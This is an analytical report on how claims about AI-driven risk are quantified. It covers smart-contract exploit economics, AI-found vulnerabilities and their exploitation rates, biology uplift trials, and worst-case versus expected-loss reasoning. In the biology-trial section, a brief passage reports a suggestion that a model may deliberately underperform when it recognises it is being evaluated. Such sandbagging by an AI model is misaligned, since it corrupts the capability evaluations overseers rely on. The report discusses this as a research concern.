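Gervais and Zhou assume that 0.1% of contracts have a usable flaw, that each side wins the race half the time and that a scan costs $3. The attacker therefore breaks even on an exploit worth $6,000, which brings in 0.001 × 0.5 × $6,000 = $3 per scan, and profits from anything larger. The defender is an outsider who reports flaws for a reward, typically 10% of the value at risk, and so needs flaws worth $60,000 to break even.

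The attacker's break-even value of $6,000 assumes that 0.1% of contracts have a usable flaw. If only one in 100,000 does, the break-even value rises to $600,000. SCONE-bench offers a partial check on the 0.1%, since GPT-5 exploited 0.07% of the contracts without known flaws, which is fairly close. Profit also depends on reaching the money before rivals do. If rivals had taken half of GPT-5's $3,694 first, its $218 profit would have become a loss of about $1,600.

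The formula also omits the chance that the tool fails when there is a flaw to find. In the tests on past thefts, the best model, o3-pro, succeeded in 54.2% of its runs. Including that success rate raises the break-even value from $6,000 to about $11,000.

A longer version of the model includes the success rate and the delay before anyone scans a contract, during which somebody else may exploit the flaw. Gervais and Zhou measured how long the flaw had existed before the theft in 19 past cases, and combined these times with the running times and success rates of each AI model. The table gives the resulting chance that an agent produces a working exploit in time.

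| Delay before scanning | o3-pro (best) | Gemini Flash (worst) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.5% | 13.6% |
| 1 hour | 45.3% | 12.7% |
| 1 day | 27.0% | 7.6% |
| 7 days | 21.0% | 5.9% |

A week's delay cuts the chance of success by a little more than half. The paper's abstract gives a much steeper fall, from 86–89% to 6–21%, but the first range is the chance of finishing in time if the agent finds an exploit, while the second also includes the chance of finding one. The paper is also inconsistent about profitability. In the text, o3-pro stays profitable after a 30-day delay when 0.1% of contracts are vulnerable, but the caption of the accompanying chart gives the required share as 0.6%.

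Gervais and Zhou infer that widespread scanning could favour attackers, because a thief keeps the whole value of an exploit while an outside researcher gets a tenth. This worry is reasonable for reward programmes but applies less to a contract's own developer, who stands to lose the full value and can scan the code before release, when attackers cannot yet exploit it. Gervais and Zhou also note that their timing data come from a period when attackers lacked tools for such scanning, and would no longer apply if attackers had them.

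The result is an expected profit per scan, but contract owners need an expected loss per year. Calculating that would require the number of people scanning and the number of contracts they scan. The break-even value helps estimate the number of people scanning, because people are more likely to attempt profitable thefts.

### From flaws found to flaws used

Most software doesn't hold money, so claims about it usually count flaws instead. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, an effort to use AI to find flaws in widely used software, and announced "thousands of additional high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities". A count like this measures what attackers could exploit, and they use only a small share of the flaws that exist.

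Earlier research on smart contracts had measured some of the drop-off. In *Do Automated Fixes Truly Mitigate Smart Contract Exploits?* (2025), researchers tried to exploit 143 contracts that a standard dataset labels as vulnerable and succeeded with 91. Most of the others had flaws that existed only in theory, for instance because only the owner could reach them, and one was a trap for thieves. *An Empirical Study on Real Bug Fixes from Solidity Smart Contract Projects* (2022) cites a 2021 survey by Perez and Livshits, which found that attackers had exploited at most 2% of the contracts that six research projects had flagged as vulnerable.

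So far, attackers seem to exploit flaws that AI finds in general software at about the same rate as published flaws overall. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, July 2026) checked 1,061 published flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery against the security company VulnCheck's catalogue of flaws with evidence of real attacks. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061, or 1.3%. Across all software, the number of flaws added to the catalogue in the first half of 2026 was 1.4% of the number published in that period. The comparison is rough, because some of the newly exploited flaws were years old, but it gives no sign that attackers prefer the flaws AI finds.

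The latest figures for Project Glasswing are from 9 November 2026, in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

| Project Glasswing, November 2026 | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Findings in Anthropic's public ledger | 37,966 |
| Findings that Anthropic has made public | 7,349 |
| Entries in the CVE catalogue that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic | 442 |
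| Findings marked as fixed in the ledger | 217 |
| CVE entries with evidence of real attacks | 2 |

Two out of 442 is 0.45%. Anthropic has kept four-fifths of the 37,966 findings private, and attackers would have to find those themselves, so dividing by the full total, which gives 0.005%, would be misleading.

VulnCheck sells information about which flaws attackers use, and the title of its article makes its opinion of the project clear. VulnCheck also questions whether the findings are real. Anthropic's ledger puts the share of true findings at 94.2%, but the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine, though one project is a small sample. The low number of fixes is harder to interpret than VulnCheck's article suggests, because it could also increase the danger.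 If most of the 7,349 public findings are real and nobody has fixed them, attackers have a list to work from.

### Severity scores and exploitation forecasts

The "high" and "critical" in Anthropic's announcement are standard severity labels. Most organisations measure severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a 0-to-10 scale maintained by FIRST, an international association of security teams. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical. The basic score combines how hard the flaw is to exploit, such as whether an attacker needs a password, with how much damage a successful attack would do to the affected system. It does not include the likelihood that anyone will attack.

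FIRST also publishes a forecast, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which gives the probability that attackers will exploit a particular flaw somewhere in the world within the next 30 days. A statistical model calculates this probability from the flaw's characteristics and records of past attacks, and the scores change daily. Most flaws get a very low probability, including many with a high CVSS score.

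Worst-case exposure and expected loss can rank the same problems in opposite orders. Suppose a warehouse has faulty locks on its main store, where a burglary would cost $1 million, and its office, where one would cost $50,000. The main store has the greater worst-case exposure. But if the chance that burglars exploit the faulty lock this month is 0.1% for the main store and 10% for the office, the expected losses are $1,000 and $5,000. The owner should probably repair the office lock first, unless losing $1 million would bankrupt the business.

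EPSS provides only part of an expected-loss estimate. It gives the chance that a flaw will be attacked somewhere, which can be much higher than the chance of an attack on one company, and it leaves out how much the attack would cost. Multiplying it by the CVSS score doesn't produce an expected loss, because CVSS points aren't amounts of money and a flaw that scores 10 may cost far more than twice as much as one that scores 5. EPSS also covers only flaws in the CVE catalogue, so most of the Glasswing findings have no forecast. Because EPSS is trained on past attacks, its forecasts could take time to adjust if AI changes which flaws attackers choose.

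### How far to trust the low exploitation rate

Garrity concludes that AI-assisted discovery has had a "real but modest" effect so far. The low rates support this conclusion for 2026 up to November, but they are less reliable as a forecast.

Attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its publication. VulnCheck had traced only 126 CVE entries to Project Glasswing in July, and it added the rest of the 442, more than 300, over the next 15 weeks or so. If the general rate of 1.4% applied to all 442, attackers would eventually use about six, which is compatible with their having used two by November.

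Nobody sees every attack, either. VulnCheck runs real but deliberately vulnerable computers to catch attackers, and these detected attacks on only 61 of the 495 flaws it added to its catalogue in the first half of 2026. CISA's official list included just 12 of those 61. The 1.3% is therefore a minimum. The comparison with other software is more reliable than the percentage, because missed attacks lower both rates, though not necessarily by the same proportion.

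Attackers are also getting faster by some measures. The median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of its use fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) also finds that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation. But attackers used roughly 200 flaws per half-year within 31 days of publication, as they had in 2024 and 2025, even though the number of published flaws had risen sharply. The share that attackers used on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%.

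Claims about speed depend heavily on the choice of average. ProjectDiscovery's *the vulnerability curve bent with the ai curve* cites a figure from the security company Mandiant that attackers took an average of five days to exploit a flaw in 2023. Mandiant had removed 15 outliers, and including them raises the average to 47 days. For 2024 and 2025 the average is negative, because so many attacks came before the flaws were published. A median, like VulnCheck's, is less sensitive to extremes.

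The most serious limitation is that an exploitation rate counts every flaw equally, while a few flaws cause most of the losses. The median theft in CyberChainBench was $49,000 and the mean was $2.1 million. The largest, at $513 million, made up nearly half of the total. There is no comparable list of losses for ordinary software, but the pattern is probably similar. The October 2026 emergency over PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, involved only two critical flaws, and a single flaw that let a computer worm spread by itself could cost more than thousands of others together. Estimating expected loss for software therefore requires both the share of flaws that attackers use and an estimate of how large the rare, very costly attacks could be.

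## Biological claims stated as deaths an attack could cause

Thefts from smart contracts are common enough to count, but nobody is known to have started an epidemic with an AI system's help, so people who make claims about biological risk have to infer a death toll. They usually argue that because an AI model answers difficult questions about viruses better than specialists do, and an engineered epidemic could kill millions of people, the model endangers millions of people.

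The claim about expert questions rests on a capability evaluation, and the claim about millions of deaths is a worst-case exposure. Even if both are true, the conclusion may not follow, because it also depends on whether anyone attempts an attack, whether they succeed in practice, whether somebody stops them and whether an outbreak spreads. Estimating expected deaths requires a probability for each of these steps, and estimating marginal risk also requires the same probabilities for a world without the model.

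### Public statements that come close

Laboratories and journalists seldom make the whole argument. More often they supply one or two links, and readers add the death toll themselves.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added stricter safeguards because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education who tried to develop biological weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and wrote that the biology and hacking skills of such models "pose a substantial risk of uplift" to malicious users. "Risk" here means the chance that an attacker performs better, and several more steps would have to follow before anyone died.

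The press example comes closer to the full argument. The headline of *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), from MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, translates roughly as "The day AI gives birth to biological weapons: the shock of 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours". The summary mentions AI executives' warnings about human extinction. The 40,000 molecules were candidate designs on a computer, and toxic chemicals don't spread from person to person. But the summary also mentions that users had asked Anthropic's models how to make dangerous pathogens, and that quite a few scientists think existing protections are sufficient.

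| Statement | What it supplies | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic on Claude Opus 4 | Possible help for people with basic training | Whether anyone tries, succeeds in practice or is stopped, and whether an outbreak spreads |
| Anthropic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Possible uplift, and safeguards meant to stop misuse | How many people try, how often they succeed in practice, and whether an outbreak spreads |
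| MIT Technology Review | A count of designs, a worst case, users who asked, and opinions on existing protections | How often anyone succeeds in practice, whether an outbreak spreads, and a probability for any link |

Anthropic was explaining why it had added safeguards, and a capability result can justify a precaution without an estimate of deaths. It is a mistake, though, to combine "we cannot rule out uplift" with the death toll of a pandemic as if every step between the two were certain to happen.

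### Scores on expert questions

The first step of the argument often relies on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about solving problems in laboratory experiments. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) report in a review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, that virologists averaged 22.1% on questions within their own specialities, while the best model in the original study scored 43.8%. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists. Claude Mythos Preview later reached 57.4%, according to *Section 2*, an online digest of the model's system card (a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks).

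These percentages measure the quality of advice, not the probability of success in a laboratory. Virologists who get 22% of the questions right work with viruses for a living, while a model that gets 57% right needs somebody to do the physical work. How much the probability of success rises with better advice is a separate question.

Benchmarks can also stop being useful as models improve. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks no longer provide much information, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks "theorized to be relevant to real-world risks". That relevance is only theorized because nobody has checked the scores against actual attacks.

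Giving the questions to people who can consult a model is closer to real use. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) did this with eight sets of computer-based tasks in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't making full use of the models' abilities.

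That multiple needs its starting point. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on the study, gives average accuracies of 5% without AI and 17% with it. This is a large improvement, but novices with AI still got about five out of six answers wrong. (Dividing 17 by 5 gives 3.4; the published 4.16 comes from a statistical model.)

### Novices in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested practical success directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in summer 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that stand in for the work of making a virus. A random half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,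 with the safety filters switched off. The people assessing the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 76 | 77 |
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

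The AI group's success rate on the main outcome was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates nearly equal, and two more would have made the AI group's rate higher.

Other measures favoured AI slightly. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all five tasks in a model chosen after the trial, they estimated that AI raises the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, from Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, describes this as a positive trend. That seems fair, as long as nobody treats it as an established effect.

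### What the small result rules out

The trial did rule out an effect as large as many specialists had expected. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results before they came in.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
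| --- | --- | --- |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If novices with AI had a 27% chance of completing the core tasks, a group of 77 would produce four or fewer successes only about once in a million trials. The 27% figure was therefore too high for these tasks, these models and a period of eight weeks.

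A doubling is much harder to exclude. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Such an effect would also double the expected deaths if nothing else changed. "No significant difference" is therefore a poor reason to enter zero uplift in a risk estimate. The interval is more useful because it gives a range of multipliers to try.

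The 5.2% is also not the chance that a real attacker would succeed. The trial made success easier by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some of the work and not asking anyone to combine the tasks into one project. But participants could work for only four hours a day, couldn't study the tasks at home and couldn't ask another person for help, while a determined attacker might have years. The results apply to novices, and Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training in biology may benefit more from AI because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers.

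### Whether newer models have overtaken the trial

The models in the trial are more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warned against using their results as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced systems. A reanalysis suggests that better models could have made a difference.

The usual explanation for the small effect is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and a chatbot can't easily put into words. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, so hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 made choices that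 could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) finished.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the 2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models don't make, and handled badly written questions less well. This is good evidence that bad advice was part of the barrier, and that newer models could remove that part. It doesn't show how much more often novices would succeed with a 2026 model. Rodriguez and colleagues give 41% as a possible maximum because some of the people who chose wrongly might have failed at the lab work anyway.

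Most other uplift studies have been much smaller or have involved no laboratory work. The table draws on a comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

| Study | Participants | Setting | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | No laboratory work listed | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 | Laboratory | No evidence of uplift |
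| Pilot trial, 2025 | 10 | Laboratory | Trend in favour of AI, too small to be sure |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory | No significant uplift on the main outcome |

Chan and colleagues reach roughly the conclusion that the table might suggest, that AI helps with work at a computer but not in a laboratory. They caution against comparing the figures directly, because the studies measured different things. A laboratory study with eight or ten participants could also detect only a very large effect.

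Results for later models come mainly from their developers. In a virology planning trial, participants made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Claude Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Claude Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol, according to *Section 2*. The fall to 4.3 suggests that newer models help more, although the remaining errors could still make a plan fail. Participants using Opus 4.6 unexpectedly did worse than those using Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues suggest that a model may underperform when it recognises an uplift trial, in which case the score would understate what it can do.

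The most recent trial has the opposite problem, a conclusion stronger than its data support. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small study of whether Beam, the company's new model, helps novices plan more than Kimi K3 does. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. It advised caution because of the small sample and a large outlier, but these are reasons to call the effect unknown rather than immaterial. The study involved no laboratory work, though Reflection has started laboratory trials for more capable models.

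In a review of Anthropic's September 2026 assessment, MCNAIR notes that the company treats several Claude models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons. For novel weapons, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 falls below its threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thinks that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR wants new tests, more trials with human participants and independent assessments.

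So newer models probably give better advice than those in the 2025 trial, but no comparable study has measured what novices can now do with it. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected little change. After they learned the 2025 results, their median prediction for a repeat with AI was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Their earlier predictions had been too high, and they may have overcorrected.

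A large uplift in the laboratory might raise the overall risk by much less. Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median answer fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after the results. Forecasters then imagined a new trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group. They thought this fivefold uplift would raise the probability of an outbreak to 0.7%, roughly double their forecast without a large uplift. They evidently expected the other links, and accidents unrelated to novices, to keep the total from rising in proportion.

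### The record of past attempts

Trials provide little evidence about whether anyone will attempt an attack. The best evidence is history, which includes a few well-documented attacks by groups or individuals. In 1984, a religious group in Oregon made 751 people ill and killed nobody. The Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo made several biological attempts in the early 1990s, with no confirmed deaths, before killing 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995 with a chemical weapon. In 2001, contaminated letters in the United States killed five people and made 17 others ill. This list is incomplete because some failed attempts never become public, but an attack that killed thousands would be hard to miss.

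Biological attacks remain extremely rare even though the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine a year, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out. Almost no one with the skills wants to use them for an attack. The article also raises the question of whether a typical mass shooter, who has no special expertise, would choose a biological weapon over a gun if he could. The record doesn't show whether he would, because such people have never really had the choice.

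A low base rate of attempts is therefore less reassuring if AI greatly increases the number of people who could succeed. In a city where one locksmith in 100,000 is a burglar, hardly any burglaries involve lock-picking. If a new tool lets a million other people open locks, and the same share of them are burglars, ten more burglars can now open locks. The share could also be higher among people who didn't spend years training for an honest job.

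The absence of a catastrophic attack over a short period is good evidence against a high annual probability, but it can't show whether that probability is closer to one in 100 or one in 10,000.

Critics of the base-rate argument say that past attackers failed because of barriers that AI may lower. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that attackers' inexperience is a weak defence, because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills.

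These arguments show that the barrier isn't absolute. The Norwegian case is a single success, in chemistry, and nobody knows how many others tried something similar and gave up. If basic skills are enough, as Jia and colleagues argue, the most likely explanation for the shortage of past attacks is that few people want to carry one out. AI's effect on practical success would then matter less, and any effect it has on the number of attempts would matter more. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 expert meeting whose participants warned against overconfidence in both directions, since impressive outputs may not translate into real capability and today's obstacles may not last.

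AI companies could eventually supply better data on attempts, since they can see some of what users ask. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported weapons development (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). This count of worrying uses can't serve as a rate of attempted attacks, because such research can have legitimate purposes and Anthropic can't see what people do with other companies' models.

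### An estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

Some biological claims do include the likelihood of an attack. A 2025 post on an online AI safety forum dealt with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. Its author estimated that releasing such models, once they could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, would kill about 100,000 more people a year in expectation than if only models behind good safeguards had that ability. The figure is therefore a marginal risk with a stated period and baseline, conditional on open-weight models reaching that level.

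Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the author took to have killed about 30 million people. The post put the added chance of such a pandemic at "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". Exactly 0.1% would give

0.001 × 30 million = 30,000 expected deaths a year

To reach 100,000 from pandemics of that size alone, the added chance would have to be about 0.33%. Some of the total could instead come from a small chance of something much worse than COVID-19, since the author expected a heavy-tailed distribution of deaths, in which a few extreme outcomes account for much of the average. The post doesn't give the full calculation, so a reader can't tell how much each contributes.

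One commenter thought 0.1% was too low. Another doubted that enough people would try, and mentioned a contest in which Schneier had asked readers to invent terrorist plots. The entries included many cheap ways to do great damage without biology, yet terrorists hardly ever use them. The author agreed that the scarcity of potential attackers reduces the risk a lot, but replied that a handful of slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify a probability as low as 0.1%. The author also worried that publicity after a first attack could inspire others, which would make the historical rate of attempts a poor guide.

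Vasco Grilo asked whether any model supported the estimate. He also compared it with the historical average, calculating that epidemics and pandemics killed 0.0287% of the world's population in an average year between 1900 and 2023. For the 2025 population, that would be 2.36 million deaths a year, so another 100,000 would be an increase of 4.24%. Grilo said he had little idea whether this was too high or too low.

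His comparison is a useful check on scale but a weak test of the estimate. The great majority of the historical deaths come from natural outbreaks, whose frequency is weak evidence of how often people would start one deliberately. The 4% also looks small only because the baseline is so large.

The post's author replied that more formal models existed but weren't yet public. Published work now includes the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, which surveys 46 experts, and GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which models lone attackers and estimates 12,000 additional deaths a year under its own assumptions. Estimates of the probability of an outbreak still vary widely. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, the middle half of the forecasts for 2028 ran from 0.005% to 1%. For a fixed death toll, the expected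 number of deaths at the top of that range is 200 times the number at the bottom.

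## When a worst-case figure is the right one to use

Forecasters who disagree 200-fold about the chance of an outbreak may still agree on how many hospital beds a bad one would fill. A worst-case figure is the right one to use when a decision depends only on how large a loss could be, or when the decision would be the same at any plausible probability. Insurers, emergency planners and website owners all face such decisions, though most of them need a probability for their next decision.

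### The most an insurer could owe

An insurer has to know whether it could pay every claim from its worst year. Gen Re, which insures other insurers, illustrates this with an invented insurer that has sold 10,000 cyber policies. Each policy pays out at most $2 million, and the premiums bring in $150 million a year. In a normal year, about 200 customers have an ordinary incident, such as ransomware on one network, and claim $250,000 on average, so the expected loss from these incidents is $50 million.

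Now suppose 4,000 of the customers use the same AI coding assistant, and a flaw planted in it harms all of them at once. No insurer has a record of such an event, and Gen Re considers its probability impossible to estimate. The insurer can still calculate a ceiling:

4,000 policies × $2 million = $8 billion

The ceiling is about 53 years of premiums. The insurer can lower it by changing the contract. If each policy pays at most $100,000 for losses that come from a shared software supplier, the ceiling falls to $400 million. The $50 million of ordinary claims brings the total to three times the annual premium, roughly where many reinsurance contracts stop paying. Insurers can also refuse to cover an event. Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, requires its standalone cyber policies to exclude losses from state-backed attacks.

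The $400 million ceiling holds only if the insurer knows which suppliers its customers share. A supplier it missed could affect all 10,000 customers and cost the insurer $1 billion. The figure also caps only the insurer's losses. If an attack costs a customer $5 million, the lower limit doesn't reduce the damage, and the customer bears $4.9 million of it. Someone who wants to know how much the attack could harm the economy would need a different figure.

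### Risks too small to need a probability

If the ceiling is low enough, an assessor can also skip estimating the probability of a loss. Somebody who keeps $500 of tools in a shed, and could easily afford to replace them, doesn't need to find out how often burglars break into sheds. In the SCONE-bench scan of contracts with no known flaws, some contracts had as little as $1,000 available for trading. A company that can afford to lose that much doesn't need to estimate the probability of losing it either.

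But the ceiling has to cover every loss in the period. A thief who empties the shed each week takes $26,000 a year if the owner keeps restocking it. Gen Re's $400 million is likewise the cost of one event, and two suppliers could fail in the same year.

Screening also can't show that a risk warrants action. A low worst-case figure is a reason to drop the risk, but a high one is only a reason to estimate its likelihood. Screening is therefore much less useful for biological scenarios that involve contagious disease, because few of them have a low worst-case figure.

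### Planning for an emergency

A warehouse's sprinkler tank has to hold enough water for a serious fire. If such a fire happens once in 100 years, the warehouse needs an average of a hundredth of a tank per year, but the builder can't use that average to decide how big the tank should be.

Governments size their emergency services in a similar way. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) covers the most serious risks facing the country, and planners prepare for a "reasonable worst-case scenario" of each one. The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes, so it is smaller than the worst-case exposure. In the pandemic scenario, for example, half the population falls ill, although the true share could be higher, according to the guide.

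Using the same kind of scenario for every risk also makes comparisons fairer, because it stops assessors from comparing the best case for one risk with the worst case for another, according to official guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) points out that the scenario isn't a forecast, and officials score its likelihood separately from its impact. The pandemic scenario has the highest impact score, "catastrophic", and a likelihood of 5–25% over five years. Planners need the impact to decide how much protective equipment to store, and the likelihood to decide whether to spend additional money on pandemics or power cuts.

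The likelihood scale covers two years for malicious risks, such as cyber attacks, and five years for other risks, because malicious threats change faster. A 5% chance of a cyber attack and a 5% chance of a flood therefore get the same score, even though the yearly chance is about 2.5% for the attack and 1% for the flood.

Planning around a single scenario can leave a country prepared for the wrong emergency. Before COVID-19, the UK had planned mainly for pandemic influenza. In its first report, in July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that the government stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range of scenarios.

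### The $3.5 trillion cyber scenario

Lloyd's (2023) published a scenario of this kind, developed with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, for a cyber attack on a major payments system. In the headline, Lloyd's described the global economy as "exposed to $3.5trn", but in this report's terms that figure is a conditional average, not an exposure.

| Figure | Amount | What it means |
| --- | --- | --- |
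| Most severe version | $16 trillion | The loss over five years in a 1-in-1,000-year attack |
| Headline | $3.5 trillion | The average loss over five years, given that an attack happens |
| Least severe version | $2.2 trillion | The loss over five years in a 1-in-30-year attack |
| Expected loss | $140 billion | The headline figure multiplied by the probability of an attack |

The expected loss is one twenty-fifth of the headline figure. A bank checking whether it could survive the collapse of a payments system needs a figure from one of the first three rows, while an insurer pricing cover needs the figure in the last. Lloyd's published all four, so readers who look beyond the headline can choose the one that fits their purpose.

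The period that the Lloyd's figures cover is also unclear. Lloyd's gives the least severe attack a 3.32% chance of happening in the next five years, but also calls it a 1-in-30-year event. A 1-in-30-year event has a 3.3% chance of happening each year and about a 16% chance over five years. The $140 billion could therefore be an annual figure or a five-year one, which changes the annual risk by a factor of five.

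Lloyd's also admits in *Counting the economic cost*, a web page on the same scenario, that the cost and frequency of such an attack are hard to model because there are so few precedents. Gen Re would give only a ceiling for an event like this. The Lloyd's approach is more useful to someone choosing between precautions, as long as they treat the return periods as rough judgements.

### Break-even probabilities

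Some decisions depend on a probability that nobody can estimate with confidence. It can help to start from the other end and calculate the break-even probability, the likelihood at which a precaution's cost equals the expected loss it prevents:

break-even probability = cost of the precaution ÷ loss it would prevent

The warehouse guard from the first section costs $50,000 a year and would stop every break-in. A successful break-in costs $1 million on average, so the guard is worth hiring if the chance of one is above 5% a year. An owner who doesn't know the true chance is 1% only has to judge whether it is above 5%, which is much easier than estimating it.

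The loss in this formula should be the average loss from a break-in, not the worst. Using the $10 million worst case lowers the break-even probability to 0.5% and makes the guard look like a bargain. The break-even probability also depends on how well the precaution works. A guard who stops only half the break-ins prevents half the loss, which doubles the break-even probability to 10%.

The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart applied this method to counter-terrorism in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011). They calculated that US governments were spending about $75 billion a year more on domestic security than before the attacks of September 2001, and assumed that the extra spending removed 45% of the risk. For attacks that would cost $100 million each, about the scale of the failed 2010 car bombing in Times Square, the spending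 breaks even at

$75 billion ÷ (0.45 × $100 million) ≈ 1,667 attacks a year

This is more than four a day, and Mueller and Stewart concluded that the spending was excessive. (The result is a rate and not a probability because there can be more than one attack a year.)

The conclusion depends on the size of the attack. If each attack costs $200 billion, roughly the scale of September 2001, the same spending breaks even if it prevents one every 14 months. That is still far more often than such attacks have happened. Somebody who expects much costlier attacks, or thinks that attempts would multiply without the spending, could reasonably disagree, but they would have to state how costly or how frequent they expect attacks to be.

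### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, thousands of organisations had to decide what to do about two flaws in PHP before anyone could estimate the odds of an attack. The security firm Calif and OpenAI had independently reported the flaws in August, and PHP's developers kept them secret while they prepared a fix. Details leaked on 20 October, a day before the fix came out. According to Geo News' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026), the US National Security Agency told organisations to update immediately or take vulnerable systems offline.

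Many website operators chose to go offline. Graphic Online's *Websites taken down worldwide as critical cyber-security update issued* (2026) reports that Finland shut down its government's public web services and the Wikimedia Foundation took down several systems as a precaution. The News International's *Cybersecurity warning* (2026) adds that 32 UK government services were unavailable and four were only partly working. Belgium's foreign ministry took its sites down even though the national cybersecurity centre had recorded no attacks on Belgian websites.

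The number in the headlines was an estimate of exposure by the security firm Wiz, which said the flaws affected "roughly 70%" of the internet. The BBC could not verify the estimate.

A break-even calculation shows why going offline could still be sensible. Suppose the warehouse owner hears that burglars have learned to open the type of lock on the doors, and new locks will arrive tomorrow. Guarding the building overnight costs $2,000, which is worthwhile if the average loss is $1 million and the chance of a break-in that night is above 0.2%. On an ordinary night the chance is about 0.003%. It would have to be about 70 times higher, which is plausible if every burglar in the city has also heard the news. The precaution is cheap and temporary, and an owner who waits for better evidence may be burgled before it arrives.

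The balance would be different for each website. Few people suffer if a museum's page of opening hours disappears for a day. DigiD, the Dutch national digital identity service, also went offline. Many more people suffer if they can't use it, but a break-in there could do much more damage.

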